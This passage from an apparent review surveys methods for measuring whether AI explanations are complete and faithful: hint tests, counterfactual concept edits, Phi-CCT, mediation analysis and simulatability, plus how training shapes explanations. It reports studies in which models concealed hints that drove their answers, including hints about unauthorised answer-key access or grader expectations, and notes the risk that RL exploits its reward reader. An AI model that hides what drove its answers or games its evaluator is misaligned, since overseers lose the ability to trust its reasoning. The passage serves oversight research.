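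The results also come from video, where a model may omit an event because it did not detect it, which is a different failure from omitting an event that a text states plainly. The models were given the number of events, so they did not have to decide how much to say, another common source of gaps. The study tested only smaller versions of the GPT and Gemini models and reports no human scores on the task, so its results don't show how well the strongest systems or people would do.

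### Scoring individual steps in text

Researchers who work with written reasoning have tried to score missing steps directly. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, listed nine kinds of error in step-by-step reasoning, including "missing step", and designed a score for that error. It finds the closest match in the model's text for each step of a reference solution, then takes the lowest of these similarities:

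$$\text{Missing Step} = \min_{i=1,\dots,K}\ \text{align}(r_i \rightarrow h)$$

Here *r*ᵢ is one of the *K* reference steps, *h* is the model's reasoning, and "align" is cosine similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose three hospital events match at 0.95 and the label matches at 0.60. The average is 0.86, which looks good, but the minimum is 0.60. Adding ten more well-matched events would raise the average to 0.93 and leave the minimum unchanged.

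The score still depends on how well embeddings distinguish a missing step from a reworded one. It is also hard to say how low the score must be to indicate a gap. Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold that separated damaged from undamaged reasoning in one dataset could flag nearly everything in another. Their main comparisons with human ratings don't show whether the score detects missing steps, because they used scores that need no reference solution and reported the best result across all kinds of error.

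Medical benchmarks now use measures that closely resemble causal coverage. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) defines completeness as the share of the reasoning steps in a case report that the model also states. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) uses a similar measure called reasoning recall, in which a language model judges whether each of the clinicians' reasons appears in the tested model's reasoning. Leading models omit steps more often than they write wrong ones. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), about 90% of the steps they write agree with medical knowledge, but completeness is usually between 70% and 80%.

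A percentage may not show which steps those are. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which models covered most of the administrative and communication points on a checklist but often left out urgent ones, such as sending a patient to emergency care. The review argues that leaving out an urgent point should cap the total score, however many minor points the model covers. The same reasoning applies to the pharmacy label, which counts for only a quarter of the coverage score but determines what the hospital should fix.

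### Language models as judges of completeness

Asking a language model whether an explanation is complete would need no reference, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step and deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps. Three models rated each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, their ratings still averaged between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the original solution and the deleted steps.

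Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges mistook fluent text for complete text. However, the ratings they treated as correct also came from a model, and the judges were all released in 2025, so newer models may do better.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found that small models acting as judges passed 78% to 99% of maths solutions with a required step deleted. The largest, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29% of solutions that contained an invented fact but only 5% of those with a missing step. To notice a missing step, a judge has to work out what should have been there, whereas an invented fact is in the text to be checked. But Madiraju asked the judges only whether the answer followed, so it was reasonable for them to pass a solution when they could infer the missing step.

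Models trained to score reasoning step by step also seem insensitive to gaps. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), the average result for one such test fell only from 0.89 to 0.81 as the share of deleted steps rose from 5% to 20%. In a more promising method from the same paper, GPT-5 divides a reference solution into small steps and lists those missing from the model's answer. The reference steps give GPT-5 a list to check against, so it doesn't have to find the gap unaided.

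### Text-only tasks with causal chains

The closest text-only counterpart to the film task is in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025). Allein and colleagues gave nine language models 276 cause-effect pairs from online discussions about climate change and asked them to write every causal chain that could connect each pair. OpenAI's o1 wrote about nine chains per pair, while Mistral Nemo wrote about four. Human evaluators found the chains coherent, but without reference chains, Allein and colleagues could not measure what was missing.

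In a follow-up, *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) checked the links that models proposed against 1,560 cause-effect pairs from United Nations climate reports. This tests whether the stated links are valid, but a chain in which every link is valid can still skip an event that a reader needs.

Other studies measure parts of the problem. *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) compares causal chains from news stories for causality, informativeness and coherence. *BooookScore* (2023) includes "causal omission", a missing or poorly explained reason, as one of the errors it records in book summaries. Much like Causal-QA, *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) uses questions and answers to find missing information, but it looks for relevant facts of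 any kind.

None of these text-only studies scores the same causal chains separately for similarity to a reference and for coverage of the necessary events. The clearest measurements of how much the two scores differ therefore come from Ghermi and colleagues' film clips, and the size of the difference for written stories is still unknown.

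## Testing whether an explanation reveals what drove the answer

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

### The hint test

The consultant's line in the hospital example is a small hint test. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. In the hospital example, the model picks B, the wet floor.
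2. They choose a different option, often a wrong one, and add a cue that points to it, such as "The consultant thinks the answer is C."
3. They ask again. If the model keeps its answer or moves to some other option, they set the case aside, because nothing suggests that the hint worked.
4. If the model switches to the hinted option, a person or a second model reads the explanation and judges whether it discloses the hint.

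The disclosure rate is the share of these switched cases in which the explanation discloses the hint. If the rate is 25%, the explanation leaves out the hint in three of every four cases where the hint changed the model's answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues recount, one of the cues was that the correct option had the same letter in all of the prompt's worked examples. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought and instead wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

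In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether two reasoning models disclosed the hints they had used. Some hints gave a Stanford professor's opinion, and others put the answer in fake metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For a more troubling class of hint, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

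The chains that left out the hint were substantially longer, on average, than those that disclosed it, so a wish to be brief doesn't explain these omissions. Anthropic also points out that the set-up was artificial and that the questions may have been too easy for the models to need a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down its real reasoning.

Reasoning models seem to disclose more about what influenced their answers than other models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

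### Replications in 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The analysis covers the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the chain of thought as disclosing the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size only weakly predicted them.

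The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

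The sixth kind, which moved the hinted option to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. The models disclosed social pressure less often than apparent cheating. This is a problem for anyone who relies on chains of thought, because prompts contain people's opinions far more often than stolen answers.

The rates also depend on what counts as disclosure. Young tried a second method, which searched each chain for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three judge models. This raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor's hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Most of the difference for the professor's hint is probably because the phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the chain relied on the professor's opinion.

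Many users see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. Young searched both for hint-related keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* and found much lower rates. On average, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time, with GPT-5.2 at 2.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5%. But these figures include trials in which the model ignored the hint, and when a model ignores a misleading hint, its explanation arguably doesn't need to mention it.

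When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. The answers are weak evidence for this, because the question mentioned a hint and the models could then have found it by looking back at the prompt.

All four studies tested DeepSeek-R1, with very different results:

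| Study | Cases counted | DeepSeek-R1's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta | All trials | 32.3% |
| Anthropic | Answer switched to the hinted option | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Answer switched, professor's hint only | 59% |
| Young | Answer switched to the hinted option | 74.8% |

Young gives three likely reasons for the gap between the 39% and 74.8% disclosure rates: more explicit hints, a judge with a broader definition of disclosure, and possible updates to the model. Because a disclosure rate depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, comparing models within one study is safer than comparing rates between studies.

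### Changing one concept at a time

A hint test adds an influence that would not normally be in the question. Researchers can also test whether explanations omit ordinary evidence, such as a patient's symptoms, by altering that evidence. In an example from *Walk the Talk?*, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits but never gender.

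The paper turns this comparison into a score. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The tested model then answers each version 50 times. From these answers, the researchers estimate the concept's *causal effect* (CE):

$$CE = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c' \in C'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\ \|\ P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original question, and *x* with a subscript is the version with the concept changed from *c* to *c′*. *C′* is the set of alternative values, and *P(Y | x)* gives the probability of each answer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, written D with the subscript KL, is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model chooses between two treatments and picks the first 90% of the time. If removing a symptom from the question lowers that to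 60%, the effect is about 0.31.

The *explanation-implied effect* (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question. It is negative if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter least. Because each question contains few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

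They applied this method to 30 questions from medical licensing exams, removing one piece of clinical information at a time. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o scored 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30. Clinical test results tended to have relatively large effects on the answers, but the explanations mentioned some of these results far more often than others.

In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. She arrives at the hospital alert and oriented, denies being underweight, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment.

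| Evidence | Effect on Claude's answer | Claude's explanations citing it | Effect on GPT-4o's answer | GPT-4o's explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

The patient's mental status affected Claude's answer more than anything else in the question, yet none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited the other two pieces of evidence, which had much less effect, so a doctor using the explanations to check Claude's reasoning would look at the wrong evidence. GPT-4o seldom mentioned mental status, but the effects on its answer were so small that the omission matters less.

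The method can also find influences that nobody planted. One question from a test of social bias describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always said it couldn't tell, because the story was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had made GPT-4o decline to choose, probably because of its safety training, but its explanations never cited wealth as a reason.

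All these scores are rough. With only 30 medical questions, the 90% interval for Claude's score runs from 0.01 to 0.59. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Changing one concept at a time can also miss an influence that appears in the question twice. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged. Similarly, changing the pharmacy label may not affect the answer if the nurse's tablet shows the same dose.

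### Phi-CCT

A model can raise its disclosure rate by mentioning everything, whether or not it affected the answer. Mehta found something similar after instructing models to look for and report hints. The models acknowledged every hint in the main experiment, but they also reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that had none.

Phi-CCT takes such false alarms into account. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* as a simpler form of their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT). It needs only the model's text, whereas CCT also needs the probability the model assigns to each answer. The researchers insert a random adjective or adverb into a question and record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation contains the word. Phi is the correlation between these two yes-or-no results over many insertions.

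Suppose they make 100 insertions, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | *a* = 10 | *b* = 30 |
| Word made no difference | *c* = 6 | *d* = 54 |

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{10 \times 54 - 30 \times 6}{\sqrt{40 \times 60 \times 16 \times 84}} \approx 0.20$$

This model's explanations include 25% of the words that changed its answer and 10% of the words that didn't, so a word's inclusion is only weak evidence that it influenced the answer. If the explanations included 32 of the 40 influential words and still only 6 of the others, phi would rise to about 0.71.

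If the model instead mentioned 10 of the 40 influential words and 15 of the 60 that had no influence, it would be mentioning 25% of each group. Phi would then be 0, and readers could not tell from its explanations which words mattered. The disclosure rate would still be 25%, as in the first example. Copying the whole question into the explanation would raise the disclosure rate to 100% but would not make phi positive.

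Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on the original CCT, compared with 6% for the plain disclosure rate. Larger models tended to score higher.

They also compared instruction-tuned models with models that were only pretrained and imitated human explanations in the prompt. Which group scored higher depended on the dataset, and much of the difference came from the length of the explanations. Longer explanations mentioned more of the words that influenced the answer, but also more of the words that didn't. Asking a model for more detail may therefore reduce omissions but add false claims about what drove the answer.

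Phi-CCT identifies mentions crudely, which matters more now that researchers also use it in training. If the inserted word is "secretly", a statement that the secrecy made no difference counts as a mention, but the phrase "without telling anyone" does not. Random insertions also produce odd sentences, although Siegel and colleagues used only the most natural 5%.

### Is an omission unfaithful or only incomplete?

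Zaman and Srivastava tested their claim that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still reflect the model's reasoning. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose chains omitted the hint in roughly 80% or more of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the same chains.

The *filler-token test* replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain counted as faithful, because the model had needed it to reach that answer. The *unlearning test* adjusted the model's parameters to make it less likely to produce a particular reasoning step, then prompted it to answer without a chain. If unlearning at least one step changed the answer, the chain counted as faithful.

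The table adds up their counts across question sets and kinds of hint. Every chain in it had already failed the hint test.

| Model | Passed the filler-token test | Passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 151 of 587 (26%) | Not tested |
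| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 of 890 (4%) | Not tested |

Many chains that omit a hint pass another test, but results vary widely. The largest model's chains almost never passed the filler-token test. The figures for Llama-3-8B cover only a small part of its output because most of its chains were empty or unusable.

Both tests measure whether the reasoning had any effect on the answer. They don't detect omissions, which are a separate problem. In the hospital example, the model might need its list of six events to settle on C, but the list would still leave out the consultant.

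#### More attempts at an explanation

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if a model omits a hint only because each explanation is selective, the hint should appear in some of its other attempts. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* explanations discloses the hint. If a model writes *n* explanations for the hinted answer and *c* of them disclose the hint, then for that question:

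$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Zaman and Srivastava had each model write 128 explanations per question and used those that reached the hinted answer. With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B scored nearly 0.9 on their measure at 16 samples, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples changed little when the hint was in metadata or marked the answer with black squares. They take this contrast as a sign that the measure can distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones.

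But a model that disclosed hints at random would produce a similar contrast. In the original hint test on one set of science questions, Gemma-3-4B disclosed the professor's hint in 246 of 1,427 cases, or 17%. If each new explanation had an independent 17% chance of disclosing it, 16 explanations would include at least one disclosure about 95% of the time. The model disclosed the metadata hint in only 10 of 2,282 cases, or 0.4%, so by the same calculation 16 explanations would include at least one disclosure about 7% of the time.

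In a check against human labels, the judge model also wrongly credited 11% of the chains that had not disclosed the hint, and 16 attempts give it many chances to make that mistake. Even if the judge had been perfect, faithful@k would show only that the model sometimes discloses the hint, whereas most users read a single explanation.

#### Whether the influence passes through the chain

The mediation analysis is stronger evidence that these chains are more than decoration. A hint can change the answer directly, or it can change what the model writes, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separate the two routes by combining prompts and chains from different runs:

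$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Here *p* is the average probability of the hinted answer, *x* is the plain prompt and *c* is the chain the model writes for *x*. The subscript *h* marks the versions with the hint.

Suppose the hospital model gives C a probability of 10% with the plain prompt and its original chain. If we add the consultant's line but keep the original chain, the probability rises to 35%, so the direct effect is 25 percentage points. If we instead use the plain prompt with the chain the model wrote after reading the consultant's line, the probability rises from 10% to 40%, so the indirect effect is 30 points.

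For the professor's hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect on every question set, even though the chains never disclosed the hint. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, and the indirect effect for black squares.

These chains were not just justifications added after the model had settled on an answer, but they could still mislead a reader about why the model reasoned as it did. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model supported the hinted answer by treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. In the hospital case, the consultant's opinion could similarly prompt a medical argument that leads the model to its answer, and a reader would have no way of knowing where the argument came from.

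#### The reply

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. That doesn't settle whether an omission counts as unfaithful. Their definition of completeness, which requires only the critical causes, answers that question better. They call a chain of thought that leaves out an internal shortcut "lossy, not false", but judge an undisclosed hint more harshly because the chain then describes a decision process the model didn't use.

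Lack of space is a poor explanation for why a model omits a hint, since mentioning a consultant takes only a few words and, in Anthropic's experiment, the chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that included it. Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that a failed hint test doesn't show that the rest of the chain is false. They also warn that developers might respond to such tests by training models to mention hints without getting them to report other influences any more often.

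### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question, a property called *simulatability*. This test is harder than Zaman and Srivastava's standard of reproducing the original answer.

In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five other models then read about a second patient, who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. They predict what the first model will say about this patient, once without seeing its explanation and once after reading it. The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

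$$NSG = \frac{A_{with} - A_{without}}{1 - A_{without}}$$

*A* is the accuracy of the predictions. If the explanations raise it from 70% to 80%, they have removed a third of the errors, so the NSG is 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG was between 11.0% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests a model's explanations contain some information about the model that an outside observer can't supply.

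However, some explanations were badly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Gender evidently affected the choice, but the first explanation had left it out.

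When the models predicted people's incomes, badly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the two people differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues think such omissions mostly reflect models' trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, rather than an attempt to hide bias.

They also argue that hint tests will become less informative as models improve and stop falling for hints. Hints still changed the answers of the 12 models in Young's study in 20% to 45% of trials, depending on the model. Simulatability also has limits. The questions all had two possible answers and came mostly from simple tables of data, and even the best explanations removed only about a third of the prediction errors.

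### Which tests would catch the consultant's line

Suppose the hospital model again picks C because of the consultant, but its explanation lists all six events without mentioning the consultant. The different tests would give very different results for this explanation.

| Test | Result for this explanation | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Fails it | Omitted influences other than the planted hint |
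| Concept-level test | Finds the omission if researchers treat the consultant's opinion as a concept | Influences that appear in the question twice |
| Phi-CCT | Counts one omission among many cases | Whether a mention describes the influence correctly |
| Filler-token and unlearning tests | May pass it | Any omission, if the reasoning still affects the answer |
| Faithful@k | May pass it if another attempt mentions the consultant | The omission in the explanation that the user reads |
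| Mediation analysis | Measures how much of the consultant's influence passes through the chain | Whether a reader could recognise that influence |
| Simulatability | Finds the omission only if a test question changes or removes the consultant's line | Influences that stay the same in every test question |

Tests can find an omission only if someone varies the right part of the prompt. If nobody thinks to remove the consultant's line, the explanation will look complete. This is why Barez and colleagues treat a low disclosure rate as evidence of unfaithfulness but don't take a high one as proof that a model discloses everything important.

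## What token-level fine-tuning teaches about explaining

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning on example explanations to teach a model to explain. This training scores the model one token at a time. It doesn't directly measure whether a finished explanation covers the causal chain or includes the factors that led the model to its answer.

### The next-token loss

During fine-tuning, the software shows the model a prompt and the first part of a reference explanation, then records the probability that the model gives to the reference's next token. It does this at every position in the text. The *loss* is the average of minus the logarithm of these probabilities:

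$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *T* is the number of tokens in the reference, *y* with the subscript *t* is one of those tokens, and *y* with the subscript *<t* is all the tokens before it. The loss is 0 if the model gives every reference token a probability of 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

Suppose a reference explanation of the hospital accident has 100 tokens, and the clause about the pharmacy label takes up 10 of them. The model gives each of those 10 tokens a probability of 0.2 and each of the other 90 a probability of 0.80. Two quite different improvements then lower the loss by the same amount:

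| Improvement | Calculation | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 tokens about the label rise from 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 × ln 2 ÷ 100 | 0.069 |
| The other 90 tokens rise from 0.80 to 0.864 | 90 × ln 1.08 ÷ 100 | 0.069 |

A model can therefore lower its loss as much by slightly raising the probability of the other tokens in the text as by doubling the probability of every token in the decisive clause.

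The clause's 10 tokens make up 10% of the text but about 44% of the starting loss, because the model gives them low probability. Training also pushes harder on improbable tokens than on probable ones, so the loss doesn't neglect the clause. But the same is true of any improbable word. If the reference gave the nurse's surname, its tokens might be just as improbable, and the formula would then give them as much weight as the label, because it has no term for how much an explanation depends on a token.

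At every step, the model also receives the reference text so far. When it predicts "label", its input already includes "The clerk's error went onto the pharmacy", so the word is easy to predict. When the model writes on its own, it has to start that clause itself. Whether the label appears may depend on a single token, such as "went" rather than "led", and that token is only one of the 100 in the average.

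### Three possible sources of a gap

There is a good theoretical reply to all this. For a whole text, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + D_{KL}(q\ \|\ p)$$

Here *q* is the distribution of reference explanations for the prompt and *p* is the model's distribution. The entropy *H(q)* measures how varied the references are, and training can't change it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 only if the two distributions match.

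With unlimited data and a large enough model, training would reproduce the patterns in the references exactly. If 90% of the references mentioned the label, 90% of the model's explanations would too. The equal weighting of tokens would affect only how quickly the model got there. So steps must go missing for another reason, either because the references skip them, because training stops before the model matches the references, or because the references word the same step in several ways.

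#### References that skip steps

The clearest evidence that models copy gaps comes from an extreme case, in which the references omit the whole reasoning trace. A reasoning model normally writes this trace between special markers before it responds. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions, using reference responses that gave a short explanation and an answer but no trace.

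Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing usable traces for chemistry questions, while their accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%. Anyone who checked only the answers would have thought the training had worked. The problem also spread to other subjects. On school maths problems, Qwen3-8B wrote a usable trace only 60% of the time. It got 98% of the answers right when it wrote one, but only 80% overall.

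Twist and colleagues then kept an empty trace in each reference but left it out of the loss, so that training no longer rewarded the model for writing nothing there. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept far more of their traces, which suggests that training on the empty trace had caused much of the damage. Llama-R1-8B, however, wrote usable traces for 71% of chemistry questions when the loss included the empty trace and for 62% when it did not. Its traces disappeared completely only when the references had no trace markers.

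Adding traces written by GPT-5-mini to the references also helped in most cases. Llama-R1-8B then wrote usable traces nearly 100% of the time. The exception was Olmo-3-7B, which wrote usable traces only 24% of the time on chemistry, mostly because it left its traces unfinished.

These experiments measure whether a trace is present, complete and separate from the answer. They don't measure whether a trace includes every necessary step, so their support for the idea that models copy smaller gaps is only by analogy.

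#### Several acceptable wordings

A model can match its references perfectly and still leave out a step that most of them include. Suppose that after the words "The clerk's error", 60% of the references mention the label, in three equally common ways that begin with "went", "appeared" and "was". The other 40% skip the label, and all of them continue with "led".

A perfectly trained model gives each of the first three words a probability of 20% and gives "led" 40%. If the software picks words in proportion to their probabilities, 60% of the explanations will mention the label. If it always picks the most probable word, none of them will.

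This follows from the arithmetic, but finding out how often it happens in practice would require an experiment that varies the number of wordings while keeping the facts the same.

### Fine-tuning compared with rewards

Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev kept only Causal-QA questions that the reference chains answer, so the references in their film task contain the tested facts. If a model trained on these references still leaves those facts out, gaps in the references can't be the main cause.

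They trained Qwen3.5-9B in two ways, separately and in combination. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained once on each of 14,175 reference chains. In reinforcement learning, it wrote several chains for each film clip, and training made those that scored above their group's average more likely. Each chain could earn up to three points: one for valid formatting, up to one for similarity to the reference, and up to one for the share of questions the reader answered correctly.

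The hospital story shows why the question score matters. There, a complete but reworded chain scored 80% for similarity, and a chain without the label scored 81%. If the reader can answer both questions from the complete chain but only one from the other, the totals are 2.80 and 2.31, so training favours the complete chain. Without the question score, they would be 1.80 and 1.81, and training would favour the chain without the label.

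These are the results on the CMD-CC film clips:

| Training | Similarity (SODA-Embedding) | Causal-QA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.3 | 24.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.9 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 63.3 | 29.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the Causal-QA reward | 60.1 | 26.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without the similarity reward | 57.0 | 37.8 |

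Fine-tuning raised similarity by nearly eight points but Causal-QA by only three. Reinforcement learning raised Causal-QA by almost eleven points with all three rewards, and by sixteen without the similarity reward. The base model could evidently learn to include more of the tested facts in its chains, but imitating references that contained those facts was an inefficient way to teach it to do so.

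Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may even hurt performance. When the researchers dropped the similarity reward for a model that had already been fine-tuned this way, it scored only 27.8 on Causal-QA, ten points less than the model that went straight to reinforcement learning. They attribute this to a training penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A model that starts out imitating the references fluently therefore tends to keep imitating them.

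We can't tell from the comparison whether limited training or varied wording was the bigger problem. One pass through the references may have been too little. The researchers blame the loss function because it penalises any departure from the reference's wording, even when the meaning is the same. Training for longer, or on several paraphrases of each chain, would help separate the two explanations.

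#### When the reward is also the metric

The larger problem is that the same scores served as both reward and test, or as Ghermi and colleagues put it, "The reward you optimize is the metric you win." A model trained on one small reader's scores might learn to state more of the causal chain, or just which phrasings lead that reader to the right option. The question bank for the test clips was new to the model, but the reader was the same.

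They therefore had GPT-5.6-Luna, which had played no part in the training, rate the chains from 0 to 5. The average rating on CMD-CC rose from 2.59 for the untrained model to 2.83 after fine-tuning and 2.92 after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On the silent films of SF20K-CC, the averages were 2.41, 2.55 and 2.58.

This is only partly reassuring. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning according to the new judge, but from reinforcement learning according to Causal-QA. This may be partly because the judge rated overall quality, and language-model judges often overlook missing steps. More importantly, the published ratings don't include the model that scored 37.8, whose training most rewarded exploiting the reader. Having people answer the questions from that model's chains would check for this directly.

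Even if we take the score at face value, the reader still failed on 62% of the questions.

### Training on explanations made of random words

Fine-tuning on explanations often improves a model's answers, but an experiment with random words gives reason to doubt that this improvement means the model has learned the reasoning in those explanations.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate how natural, comprehensive and on-topic conversations were. Other language models had supplied the ratings and the explanations for them. Training on both ratings and explanations gave better results than training on ratings alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and rated quality.

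The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words. The table shows the error in the model's naturalness ratings, averaged over seven test sets. The random words used for the table came from the real explanations, and common words appeared more often.

| Explanations in the training data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0160 |
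| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0159 |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

The random words produced about a third of the improvement that real explanations did, although they contained no reasoning. Words picked at random from a dictionary helped much less, and on several test sets they were no better than no explanation. So the choice of words matters even when their order is meaningless. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as noise that stops the model from memorising the training ratings.

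Real explanations did better than every random version, so their content or structure contributed something. The benefit may not have come from the reasoning, though. Explanations shortened to 25–50 words, which usually opened with an overall verdict, worked about as well as full-length ones. Text explaining how confident the rater was also helped about as much as text giving reasons for the rating.

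If this carried over to the hospital story, a model trained on explanations that stopped after the first sentence could learn to pick "clerical error" more reliably. The result comes from only one small model and one kind of rating task, and the researchers didn't score the explanations the model wrote afterwards. But it shows that better answers are poor evidence that a model has learned to explain them.

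### Cutting the middle out of reasoning chains

Steps in the middle of a chain are the ones most at risk, and removing them from the training data need not lower accuracy. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, fine-tuned two models on 1,000 questions with long reasoning traces written by a larger model. They divided each trace into steps and compared the effects of keeping different parts. These are average scores on three sets of maths and science questions:

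| Part of the trace kept | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
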